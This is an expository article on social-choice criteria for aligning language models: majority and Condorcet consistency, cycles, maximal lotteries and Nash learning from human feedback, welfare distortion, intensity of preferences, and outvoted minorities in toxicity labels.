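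| Features | All verdicts, BT | All verdicts, LP | Unanimous verdicts, BT | Unanimous verdicts, LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.71% | 23.48% | 8.34% | 9.26% |
| 500 | 20.50% | 13.31% | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 768 | 17.51% | 1.39% | 2.24% | 0.44% |

Nasipuri and colleagues report that with all 768 features, the program reduces violations from 17.51 to 1.39 per cent, removing about nine in ten. The 16.12 per cent reduction they cite is in percentage points. With 150 or 500 features, the program violates fewer verdicts overall than Bradley–Terry but more of the unanimous ones.

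The results cover only the comparisons the researchers used to fit the weights, so they don't show how well the weights would predict verdicts on new statements. A method designed to satisfy as many verdicts as possible should do well on this measure, especially with 768 weights and only four statements per question. The Bradley–Terry fit was also limited to weights between −1 and 1 and to at most 100 steps, which may have made it look worse.

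### Verdicts the model cannot express

PMC applies only when the reward model can express the majority's ranking. In their conference slides, Ge and colleagues add "if possible" to the requirement. Some exemption seems reasonable, because a requirement that no weights can meet can't help a developer choose between fitting methods. If the features can express every annotator's ranking, majority consistency needs no exemption, but the Condorcet criterion still does, as the response M shows.

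However, PMC's exemption is too broad. If a linear reward can match every majority verdict except one, PMC no longer requires it to match any of them. A better criterion would require the reward to come as close as possible to the majority's ranking, but people can reasonably disagree about what counts as close. With even-handedness as the only feature, LCPO gives priority to the unanimous verdict and ranks B, C, A, while the program of Nasipuri and colleagues counts verdicts equally and ranks A, C, B, the reverse. LCPO's ranking seems better here, since A, C, B contradicts a unanimous verdict on one pair to match 51 per cent majorities on the other two.

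The exemption also applies only to the fitting method, not to the developer's choice of features. The developer described the responses by even-handedness and left out directness, which is what the annotators disagree about. Once the developer adds directness, the reward can express all six rankings, so majority consistency again requires the majority's ranking. LCPO then returns A, B, C, but the Bradley–Terry fit still returns B, A, C.

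## Three annotators in a cycle: when there is no Condorcet winner

Suppose only three annotators judge the responses about assisted dying, where A is the direct answer, B the balanced one and C the refusal. One ranks them A > B > C, another C > A > B, and the third B > C > A. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No response beats both of the others, so the developer can choose any of them without violating the Condorcet winner criterion.

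A Condorcet winner is attractive mainly because no majority prefers another response to it. In a cycle, whichever response the developer chooses, two of the three annotators will agree on one they like better, and no rule can prevent that. The cycle limits how often the criterion applies, but it isn't a good reason to reject the criterion where a Condorcet winner exists.

This example shows that the criterion permits too much. If the developer adds an abusive response D, which all three annotators rank last, there is still no Condorcet winner, so the criterion permits choosing D. A stronger requirement, Smith consistency, rules this out by requiring the choice to come from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that all beat every response outside the group. Here the set contains A, B and C. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the set.

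If Condorcet winners are rare, the criterion will seldom apply. The conflicts over combined groups and absent voters, which arise only when some electorate lacks a Condorcet winner, will also be more common.

### More responses or more annotators

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, by Liu, Long and colleagues, proves that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In the simplest version, each annotator ranks the responses at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three annotators and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. If 300 responses are split into 100 groups of three, each group independently has a 5.6 per cent chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent.

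This result holds for any fixed number of annotators from three up. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) mistakenly cites it as a result about a growing pool of annotators. If annotators rank three responses at random, the probability of a cycle levels off at about 8.8 per cent as the number of annotators grows.

A cycle somewhere among the responses also doesn't mean that there is no Condorcet winner. In the earlier example with W, X, Y and Z, the last three form a cycle but W beats them all. (The reverse does hold: without ties, a set of responses with no Condorcet winner must contain a cycle.) Liu and colleagues therefore prove a separate result about winners. With m annotators and n responses, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks roughly in proportion to

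n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three annotators this is 1/√n, and for any even number it is 1/n. This is much slower than the rate at which cycles appear. With three annotators and 100 responses, a cycle is practically certain, but a Condorcet winner still exists about one time in four. Pairwise majority consistency (PMC), which requires nothing once there is a cycle anywhere, would then almost never apply, while the Condorcet criterion would still apply in a quarter of cases.

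Random rankings are unrealistic because some responses are better than others. Liu and colleagues therefore extend both results to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight. An annotator picks each response as her first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks her second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The probability of a Condorcet winner still goes to zero as the number of responses grows, as long as the weights stay within fixed bounds. This holds even if a minority of the annotators have arbitrary preferences.

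However, the cycles in this model come from the small number of annotators. Suppose one response has ten times the weight of each of 1,000 others. It is the Condorcet winner, since 91 per cent of the population prefers it to any given rival. A panel of three would still prefer a given rival about 2.3 per cent of the time, so the best response would lose to about 23 of the 1,000 on average. A panel of a hundred would almost certainly prefer the best response to all of them. The population shares in the Luce model follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so a reward model could represent them perfectly. The theorem shows that small panels produce cycles, but it gives no reason to expect them in the population.

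The bounds on the weights matter too, because they imply that an annotator has at least some fixed chance of preferring each new response to the best one. That is unrealistic for gibberish, which makes up most possible strings of text, but more realistic for paraphrases, which annotators may find about equally good. However, a cycle among ten wordings of the direct answer would hardly matter to a developer who wants to know whether the model should answer directly at all.

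Cycles in the population are still possible. Liu and colleagues also randomly drew population shares for the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 per cent of the draws produced a cycle. Population cycles are the relevant kind, but real preferences are not random draws, so the rate in practice may differ.

### Cycles in real data

No published study appears to measure how often the majority preferences of human annotators form cycles over language model responses. Liu and colleagues cite a cycle that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard found in survey data in 2001, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often cycles occur.

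In a different setting, *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. The candidates were the models, and the "voters" were measurements such as accuracy, running time and length of output. These often conflict, since a more accurate model may be slower. The search covered every set of three measurements out of six, and a subject counted if it had a single cycle among any three models. The result is more relevant to a developer who combines several criteria than to one who combines people's judgements.

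*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) deliberately constructs cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, by comparing different pairs on different qualities. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. This produced four test sets of 216 to 363 cases. They show how even one annotator could produce a cycle if her criteria changed between comparisons, but not how often that happens.

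Dong and colleagues look for the effects of cycles in reward models that compute each score from an embedding. If two responses have the same features, they must get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss, which is the loss beyond that of a perfect prediction of the annotators' shares, into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from giving each response a single score, because such scores may be unable to match the shares even when the model can tell the responses apart.

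They illustrate this with a cycle like that of the three annotators, in which each response beats the next by two to one. Suppose the model has one feature, and A and C have the same value of it. The model must give A and C equal rewards, so it predicts an even split between them, although two-thirds of annotators prefer C. A second feature lets the model tell all three responses apart, but it still can't fit the cycle. To match the two-thirds shares, A's reward must exceed B's by ln 2, B's must exceed C's by ln 2, and C's must exceed A's by ln 2. These gaps add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, but the gaps around any loop must add up to zero.

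| Features | Embedding loss per pair | Agreement cost per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (A and C look the same) | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Two (all three differ) | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The total is the same in both rows. The additional feature exposes the cycle but doesn't make the predictions worse. More generally, adding features cannot worsen a model's best possible fit, because the model can always ignore them.

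Dong and colleagues nevertheless argue that a richer embedding can increase the total loss. They tested this on simulated data and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of model responses in conversations). They converted the ratings and rankings into comparisons and used a pretrained language model to produce the features. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

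The decomposition predicts the first two trends. If each richer set of features keeps all the distinctions of the previous one, the rise in the total needs another explanation, such as an imperfect fit. The agreement cost also does not measure the number of cycles. In the original example with 51 and 49 per cent, A is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle, yet the agreement cost is about 0.113 per pair, twice that of the three-way cycle. The experiments therefore show that a single score fits these preferences imperfectly, but not how often there is no Condorcet winner.

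### Maximal lotteries

A developer still needs a rule for cases with no Condorcet winner. The rule can choose a probability distribution over responses instead of a single response. A maximal lottery is a distribution that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. Brandl and Brandt describe maximal lotteries as "probabilistic weak Condorcet winners", where a weak Condorcet winner is an option that no other option beats.

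To find one, write down the margin matrix, which gives the share of annotators who prefer the row's response minus the share who prefer the column's. For the three annotators it is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| **B** | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **C** | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the lottery gives A, B and C. Against a rival that always gives A, the lottery's expected margin is (c − b)/3, which must not be negative, so c must be at least b. Likewise, the column for B requires a to be at least c, and the column for C requires b to be at least a. The three probabilities must therefore be equal, so each is one third.

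If the margins in a cycle differ, so do the probabilities. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, 80 per cent prefer B to C, and 55 per cent prefer C to A. The margins are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two, so A gets 67 per cent, B 11 per cent and C 22 per cent. A gets the most because C, the only response that beats it, loses heavily to B.

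In the original example, where 51 per cent rank A, B, C and 49 per cent rank B, C, A, A beats each of the others by a margin of 0.02. Against a rival that always gives A, the lottery's expected margin is −0.02(b + c), which is negative unless b and c are both zero. The lottery must therefore give A all the probability. The same argument applies to any Condorcet winner, so maximal lotteries satisfy the Condorcet criterion and majority consistency.

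Maximal lotteries also satisfy Smith consistency, but they can assign zero probability to some responses in the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a single cycle, and the lottery assigns probability 1/3 to each of three responses and zero to the fourth.

### Training towards the lottery

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the share of people who prefer one response to a prompt over another. Training works like a game in which two policies compete to produce the response that people prefer. At equilibrium, neither policy can improve its chances by changing. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. This holds even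 when some annotators are indifferent, provided they choose at random.

The researchers tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by asking it to choose a favourite colour from red, green and blue. Simulated annotators supplied 2,048 comparisons for each test. The researchers trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with self-play preference optimisation, a method in the same family as NLHF.

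| Simulated annotators | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | almost always red | almost always blue |
| The same five, without green | almost always blue | almost always blue |
| Three annotators in a cycle | always green | about a third each |

In the first test, red has more Borda points than blue (7 to 6), although three of the five annotators put blue first. In the cycle, the colours have equal Borda scores, so chance variation in sampling gave one a slightly higher reward and training amplified the difference.

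The results match the theory, but the test was about as easy as possible. It used one prompt and three one-word answers, so the model could compare every possible response many times. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also present the second test as evidence that irrelevant options do not affect the result. This is true when there is a Condorcet winner and the extra option loses to it. In a cycle, removing C raises A's probability from one third to one, because A beats B by two to one.

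In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study games whose payoff is a function Ψ(t) of the share t of people who prefer a response, rather than the share itself. They prove that the game always selects a Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) when t is above one half, and less than Ψ(½) when t is below it. For continuous payoffs and no ties, Smith consistency also requires that Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½), so the payoffs at t and 1 − t are equally far from Ψ(½), in opposite directions.

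The size of a majority therefore doesn't affect whether a Condorcet winner is selected. Shi and colleagues consider this a sign of robustness, because a preference model's estimates of the shares can be wrong and still lead to the correct winner if they get every majority right. That is reassuring when 70 per cent of people prefer a response, but when only 51 per cent do, underestimating the share by two points reverses the result.

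### The penalty and the average over prompts

These guarantees assume that training can move the policy anywhere. In practice, NLHF, like RLHF, penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At equilibrium, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(w/τ), where w is the chance that an annotator prefers it to a random response from the new policy.

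The next table applies this formula to the original example, for a model that gave the three responses equally often before training.

| Penalty weight τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

With the largest of these penalties, B is more common than A, the Condorcet winner. The penalty keeps some refusals in the new policy, and B does much better against refusals than A does. If the model refused 90 per cent of the time before training and gave A and B 5 per cent each, then with a penalty of 0.1 the trained model would give A 22 per cent of the time, B 57 per cent and C 21 per cent. The standard reward model also depends on the old model's refusals, but here the dependence disappears as the penalty goes to zero. Liu and colleagues prove their results about NLHF only for that limit.

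NLHF also averages its objective over prompts. This makes no difference if the policy can respond to each prompt independently, since the best policy then uses the maximal lottery for each one. But a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so learning to be direct on one may make it more direct on others. Suppose it has to be either direct or balanced on a whole group of prompts. On two-thirds of them, 51 per cent of people prefer the direct answer, and on the rest only 10 per cent do. On average, 37 per cent prefer it, so NLHF makes the model balanced throughout. That may well be the better outcome, but it violates the Condorcet criterion on the two-thirds of prompts where the direct answer is the Condorcet winner.

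### How chance resolves the conflict between groups

Randomising avoids the conflict that Young and Levenglick found, in which two groups each accept B but the combined group does not. In the earlier example with nine voters, six formed two complete cycles. B was the Condorcet winner among the other three, but A was the Condorcet winner among all nine.

The maximal lottery for the six voters gives each option a probability of one third, and the one for the other three gives B all the probability. Under what Brandl and Brandt call population-consistency, if two groups choose the same lottery, the combined group must choose it too. These two groups choose different lotteries, so the maximal lottery for the combined electorate can give A all the probability without violating this requirement.

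This escape is somewhat technical, because B gets at least a third of the probability in each group and none when they vote together, which would still surprise a company that had announced both results. But randomising can also remove a voter's incentive to stay away. In the earlier example with eleven annotators, one who ranked B, A, C could make B win under Black's procedure by not voting. Under maximal lotteries, A gets all the probability if she votes. If she doesn't, A gets at least 75 per cent and C gets the rest, so she gains nothing.

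In their June 2026 paper, Brandl and Brandt also prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and *composition-consistency*. The second requirement concerns clones, which are options that appear next to each other in every voter's ranking. A set of clones must receive the same total probability as a single option would in its place, and the rule must divide this total among the clones as it would if they were the only options. Suppose everyone ranks a clumsier version of A immediately below A. In the three-way cycle, the two versions together must still get one third of the probability, and all of it goes to A.

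The theorem takes four milder conditions for granted:

- copying the whole electorate doesn't change the result;
- if a single voter chooses between two options, the rule doesn't give her less preferred one all the probability;
- a large enough group of voters can outweigh any fixed group, except perhaps to break ties;
- if more than one lottery is acceptable, adding some single voter can leave only one.

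Brandl and Brandt published an earlier version of the theorem with H. G. Seedig in 2016. Its input was the fraction of voters with each ranking, whereas the new proof works with a finite number of individual voters. It still requires an unlimited supply of possible options, which is more natural for written responses than for political candidates.

Both main requirements are necessary. Lottery voting, which draws one ballot at random, satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency, because only the voters who put one of the clones first affect how the clones divide their share. No deterministic rule can satisfy population-consistency together with even the part of composition-consistency that concerns the clones' total share. This is a strong argument for maximal lotteries if the developer accepts both requirements, but population-consistency matters less to a developer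 who pools all the comparisons before training.

### Objections to the lottery

Under a maximal lottery, two people who ask the same question about assisted dying might get different responses by chance, one a direct answer and the other a refusal. Language models already vary their wording, but people may reasonably object when the substance varies, especially on medical or legal questions. The lottery also leaves a majority dissatisfied in a cycle, because whichever response is drawn, two of the three annotators would have preferred the same alternative. The lottery only ensures that no annotator always gets her last choice.

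Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates are harmless, but near-copies can change the lottery however similar they are. Suppose 51 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, so A gets all the probability. The developer then adds A′, a slightly different wording of the direct answer. A few annotators dislike the new wording, so 51 per cent prefer B to A′, while 51 per cent prefer A′ to A. The three responses now form a cycle with equal margins, and B's probability rises from zero to one third. The problem is most serious for narrow majorities. If A had beaten B by 60 to 40, a copy that changed only a few annotators' preferences would also have beaten B, and B would still get nothing.

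The most important objection is that NLHF protects a minority of 49 per cent only by accident. Liu and colleagues present NLHF as a way to preserve minority preferences, because it produces a mixture whenever there is no Condorcet winner. But whether there is a Condorcet winner has little to do with how divided people are. In the original example, which has no cycle, 49 per cent of annotators put B first and B gets no probability. If the majorities instead form a cycle, each of 51 to 49, B gets a third. If only 2 per cent of the annotators, all from the larger group, moved the refusal from last place to first, there would also be a cycle, but B would get just 2 per cent. NLHF does, however, have the best possible worst-case guarantee for total welfare under some assumptions.

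Changing the payoff in the game does not solve this. Shi and colleagues consider a goal called preference matching, in which the model gives responses in proportions that reflect how many people prefer them. With only A and B, the model would give A 51 per cent of the time and B 49 per cent. A payoff that satisfies the Condorcet condition can't do this, because it makes the model give A every time. Shi and colleagues prove that giving up the condition doesn't help in general, because no smooth payoff that depends only on the pairwise shares can guarantee a unique equilibrium with the right proportions, even when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and contain no cycles.

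## A slight majority preference against a strong minority one

Majority rule counts how many people prefer a response and ignores how much they care. If 51 per cent of annotators find the direct answer about assisted dying slightly better than the balanced one, and the other 49 per cent find it much worse, the direct answer still wins. The Rae–Taylor argument doesn't meet this objection, because it assumes that everyone cares equally about every issue.

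Suppose each response has a utility for each person, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the response is for that person. A response's average welfare is its average utility across the population. Let A be the direct answer, B the balanced answer and C the refusal. In both rows of the next table, 51 per cent of people rank the responses A, B, C and 49 per cent rank them B, C, A. The rows differ only in how strong these preferences are.

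| | Utilities of A, B, C for the 51% | Utilities of A, B, C for the 49% | Average welfare of A | Average welfare of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority cares more | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.949 |
| Majority cares more | 1, 0.05, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.95 | 0.951 | 0.516 |

When the minority cares more, B has nearly twice the average welfare of A, because the majority likes both and the minority gets nothing from A. When the majority cares more, A has nearly twice the average welfare of B, because the minority finds all three responses almost equally good. A deterministic rule that uses only the rankings must choose the same response in both rows, so it gets one wrong. The Condorcet criterion requires A both times, and Borda's rule selects B both times.

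The objection therefore also counts against Borda's rule. Borda scores would equal average welfare if everyone's first, second and third choices were worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to them, but the gaps between successive choices are unequal in both rows of the table.

### What inconsistent answers reveal

So far, the annotators always choose the response they prefer. Real annotators are less consistent, and how consistently they choose can show how strong their preferences are. Someone who finds A and B almost equally good may choose A one day and B the next, while someone who strongly prefers B will choose it nearly every time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, represent this by giving each annotator her own Bradley–Terry model. If her utilities for y and z are u(y) and u(z), she chooses y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) as before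 and η measures how sharply annotators distinguish between responses. If an annotator chooses a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only once in a hundred times, η is about 4.6.

At that value of η, the two rows of the table no longer produce the same votes. B beats A by 68 to 32 when the minority cares more, and A beats B by 69 to 31 when the majority does. The majority verdict is right both times because people with slight preferences split their votes between A and B, while people with strong preferences vote consistently for the option they prefer.

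This doesn't always work, even with only two responses. The next table shows two populations that produce the same result when η is 4.6.

| People with strong preferences | Everyone else | Votes for A | Average welfare of A | Average welfare of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% value A at 1 and B at 0 | 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1 | 51% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 17% value A at 0 and B at 1 | 83% value A at 0.1 and B at 0 | 51% | 0.08 | 0.17 |

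A developer who sees that 51 per cent chose A can't tell which population it is dealing with, however many people it asks, because votes don't increase in proportion to utility. A utility gap of 0.1 raises a person's chance of choosing her favourite from 50 to 61 per cent. A gap of 1 is ten times as large but raises it from 50 to 99 per cent, so the stronger preference has only about four times the effect. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises whenever the probability of a choice is not a linear function of the utility gap.

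### How much welfare a rule can lose

A developer could instead judge a rule by its worst case. A rule's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best attainable average welfare to the average welfare the rule delivers, so a rule with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best attainable average.

Even if annotators are perfectly consistent, the Condorcet winner can have much lower average welfare than another option. Suppose the 51 per cent value A at 0.01, B at 0.005 and C at 0, while the 49 per cent value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. A is still the Condorcet winner, but B has almost a hundred times its average welfare, and shrinking the majority's utilities would make the ratio as large as we like. Gölz and colleagues cite a 2006 result that Borda's rule and all Condorcet-consistent rules have infinite distortion. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*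 (2025), no deterministic rule has bounded distortion without some assumption about utilities, and with many voters the best randomized rule picks each option with equal probability.

Gölz and colleagues obtain much better guarantees from the inconsistency of annotators. Their main comparison between standard reward learning and NLHF rests on these assumptions:

- Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a given number means the same for each person.
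- Annotators follow the formula above, with the same η for all of them.
- The annotators are a random sample of the people whose welfare matters, and there is no limit on their number.
- The developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, which gives every response some chance of appearing.
- There is a single prompt, and training can produce any distribution over the responses to it, with no KL penalty.

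Standard reward learning then always gives the Borda winner. For large η, its distortion is at least about η and at most of order η². NLHF's distortion is exactly (η/2)(1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η), which is about η/2 for large η. The next table applies the paper's formulas to three values of η.

| η | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of NLHF | Distortion of standard reward learning |
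|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | between 1.45 and 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | between 3.15 and 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

The proof for NLHF is short. Per unit of utility, a very small preference shifts a person's vote by η/4 and the strongest possible preference shifts it by σ(η) − ½. When η is 4.6, these are 1.15 and 0.49. NLHF's policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, including the one with the highest average welfare. Even if every vote for NLHF's policy came from a slight preference and every vote against it from a strong one, this would require

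(η/4) · (NLHF's average welfare) ≥ (σ(η) − ½) · (best average welfare)

The best policy's average welfare is therefore at most 1.15/0.49, or 2.34, times that of NLHF's policy. The proof for Borda's rule has to use this kind of estimate twice, so the upper limit for Borda's rule is the square of NLHF's.

No rule can guarantee more than NLHF if each annotator makes only one comparison and there are many responses. To show this, Gölz and colleagues imagine that a small minority values one response at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else slightly prefers all the other responses to it. They choose the size of the minority so that the votes on every pair split evenly. The votes then don't reveal which response the minority values, so a rule can do no better than picking at random, which will nearly always select a different one.

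### Is Borda's rule better for welfare?

The distortion results weaken the welfare argument for Borda's rule, which is that it favours widely acceptable responses. The next example, adapted from a construction by Gölz and colleagues, has three responses, X, Y and Z.

| Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 14% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 69% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
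| **Average welfare** | **0.242** | **0.170** | **0.083** |

With η at 4.6, X narrowly beats Y and beats Z by 56 to 44, so X is the Condorcet winner as well as the best response. But Z beats Y by slightly more than X does, with 51.0 per cent of the votes compared with X's 50.7. If Y makes up more than about 95 per cent of the sampled responses, Z gets the highest reward, although its average welfare is a third of X's. NLHF selects X regardless of how often each response appears in the data, provided the developer has enough comparisons of every pair.

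The Condorcet winner can still have lower average welfare than another option. Suppose 83 per cent of people value A, B and C at 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and 17 per cent value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. With the same η, A beats B by 51 to 49 and C by 61 to 39, so NLHF gives A. If all pairs are equally common, Borda's rule selects B, whose average welfare is 0.25 against A's 0.17. The populations that produce the worst results for one rule may not cause problems for the other, and nobody has shown how often real annotators resemble either kind.

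The guarantee also assumes that people with slight preferences often choose against them. But someone who slightly prefers direct answers might choose them every time on principle, and someone with a strong preference might choose inconsistently because the responses are long and hard to compare. The guarantee doesn't cover the original example, because every annotator there prefers B to C and no finite η produces a unanimous vote.

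NLHF compares more favourably with standard reward learning, at least in the worst case, when there is a limit on how far training can move the policy. Gölz and colleagues show that NLHF keeps its guarantee, measured against the best policy within the same KL distance of the starting model, while the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with η. In their example, most people badly want a response that the starting model almost never gives, and the limit prevents training from making it common. Training can only choose between two other responses, but nearly all the comparisons that determine their rewards are with the first one. The reward model then scores the response that a tiny minority loves above the one that the majority mildly prefers.

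In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. They study RLHF with clipped rewards, in which the developer limits how extreme a reward can be. If the compared responses come from the starting model itself, the distortion is at most proportional to η, as it is for NLHF. With η at 4.6, even NLHF guarantees only 43 per cent of the best average welfare, so a lay summary of the paper goes too far in describing the trained model as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. The result still weakens the exponential bound as a general argument against RLHF, especially for a developer who collects fresh comparisons from the model it is about to train.

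### Whether strength of preference should count

All these calculations assume that we can compare one person's utilities with another's. Some economists and philosophers deny this, because people's choices show how they rank options but not whether one person's strong preference is as strong as another's. In the opening example, when the majority cares more, the minority's utilities for A, B and C are 0.9, 1 and 0.95. If we rescale each person's utilities so that her worst response is worth 0 and her best 1, these become 0, 1 and 0.5. A's average welfare then falls to 0.51, just below B's 0.516. The case for A therefore depends on the claim that the minority has much less at stake than the majority.

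The case for B when the minority cares more is stronger, because everyone's utilities in that example already run from 0 to 1. We only have to give each person the same scale and accept that the majority likes B almost as much as its favourite. But using equal scales is a moral choice, since it gives someone who hardly cares about any of the responses as much influence as someone whose wellbeing depends on them.

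Distortion also requires an assumption about what a utility of 0 means. In the case where the majority cares more, subtracting 0.9 from all the minority's utilities leaves A's lead over B at 0.436 but raises the ratio of A's average welfare to B's from 1.8 to 6.8. The ratio is meaningful only if zero stands for something definite, such as a response that is useless to the person.

It seems wrong to give 51 people a slightly more satisfying answer if it causes 49 others real distress. But even if we could measure how strongly people feel, it isn't obvious that all strong feelings should count. People can feel strongly because they are intolerant, and people who are used to being ignored may have learned not to want much. An annotator may care intensely about what a model tells strangers, while the strangers themselves only want a useful answer. On a factual question, how much an annotator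 wants a response to be right is no evidence that it is. The objection to majority rule is most convincing when the strong preferences concern what a response does to the person who receives it.

Someone who thinks the strength of preferences should count can still reject averaging as the way to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first.

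A practical objection is that people would exaggerate. Suppose the developer asks everyone to rate the responses and trains towards the one with the highest average. When the majority cares more, honest ratings average 0.951 for A and 0.516 for B. If the minority claims that A is worth 0 to them, A's average drops to 0.51 and B wins. The majority can respond by rating B at 0, and A then wins by 0.51 to 0.49. Once everyone rates their favourite 1 and the other 0, averaging the ratings gives the same result as a majority vote.

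Comparisons limit how much people can exaggerate but don't remove the incentive to do so. With η at 4.6, members of this minority would choose B over A only about 61 per cent of the time. If they always chose B, A's share of the vote would fall from 69 to about 50 per cent, without anyone having to lie. An organised group that knows its answers will shape a widely used model has more reason to do this than paid annotators.

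### Questions that reveal more

A single comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is nearly indifferent between A and B from one divided equally between people who strongly prefer A and people who strongly prefer B, since both produce an even split. A developer could try to learn how strong preferences are by asking each annotator more than one question. Annotators who see the same pair twice will repeat their first choice about half the time if they are nearly indifferent, and nearly every time if they have a strong preference.

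But asking the same question twice doesn't show which side cares more. If p is a person's chance of choosing A, she chooses A twice with probability p² and B twice with probability (1 − p)². The difference is 2p − 1, the same as the difference between her chances of choosing A and B when asked once. Asking a third time does help, because the two populations that each gave A 51 per cent of the votes then give different results. If the people with strong preferences favour A, 24 per cent of annotators choose A all three times and 18 per cent choose B all three times. If they favour B, the figures are 19 and 21 per cent. This assumes that annotators judge the pair afresh each time, but real annotators may remember their earlier answers.

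Each annotator may also have to repeat the same comparison many times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) analyses a method that estimates each annotator's utility gap between two responses from her repeated answers, then averages the estimates. Ranking the responses reliably when their average utilities differ by ε requires a number of repetitions that grows at least in proportion to 1/ε². Halving the difference roughly quadruples the minimum, and recruiting more annotators doesn't make up for too few repetitions.

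Halpern and colleagues describe methods that need less data from each annotator but assume more structure. If utilities are linear in known features, then under fairly mild conditions two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover how preferences vary across the population. The developer could then optimise for average welfare, Nash welfare or some other goal. In another model, asking annotators to pick the best of three responses reveals almost everything about the distribution of utilities, under certain conditions.

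These methods infer intensity from inconsistent answers or from assumptions about how utilities depend on features. If annotators always choose what they prefer, the two sets of utilities in the opening example produce the same answer to every comparison and every best-of-three question, however often the developer asks. Response times might still distinguish them. If the minority cares more, its members should choose quickly between A and B while members of the majority hesitate, and the reverse should hold if the majority cares more. Halpern and colleagues cite work that uses response times in this way, but an annotator may also be slow because a response is long, or fast because the company pays her by the task.

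Better information would not help a developer who insists on the Condorcet criterion, at least when a Condorcet winner exists. Gölz and colleagues show that their limit of about η/2 applies to any rule that gives a Condorcet winner nearly all the probability, even if each annotator makes many comparisons. If 51 per cent of people prefer A, such a rule has to choose it even when the developer knows that the other 49 per cent have far more at stake.

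## Toxicity labels: annotators who are outvoted again and again

The 49 per cent who prefer a balanced answer about assisted dying lose that vote, but they may be in the majority on the next prompt. Majority rule is harder to defend if the same people lose on prompt after prompt. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in datasets of toxic and hateful comments, which annotators label so that companies can train moderation filters. Some of these datasets record each annotator's answers and her race, gender or politics, so researchers can check whose views the final labels reflect.

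When the only labels are "toxic" and "not toxic", Borda's rule picks the same winner as majority rule, as it does with two responses. A developer therefore could not answer the charge of unfairness by switching to Borda's rule.

### What a majority label leaves out

Typically, three to five annotators label each comment, and the developer keeps only the majority label. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of the annotators, and the developer draws five at random for each comment. About 59 per cent of these panels will contain no member of the group, and fewer than 1 per cent will contain three or more. If a comment insults the group in a way that only its members recognise, the majority label will be "not toxic" more than 99 times in 100.

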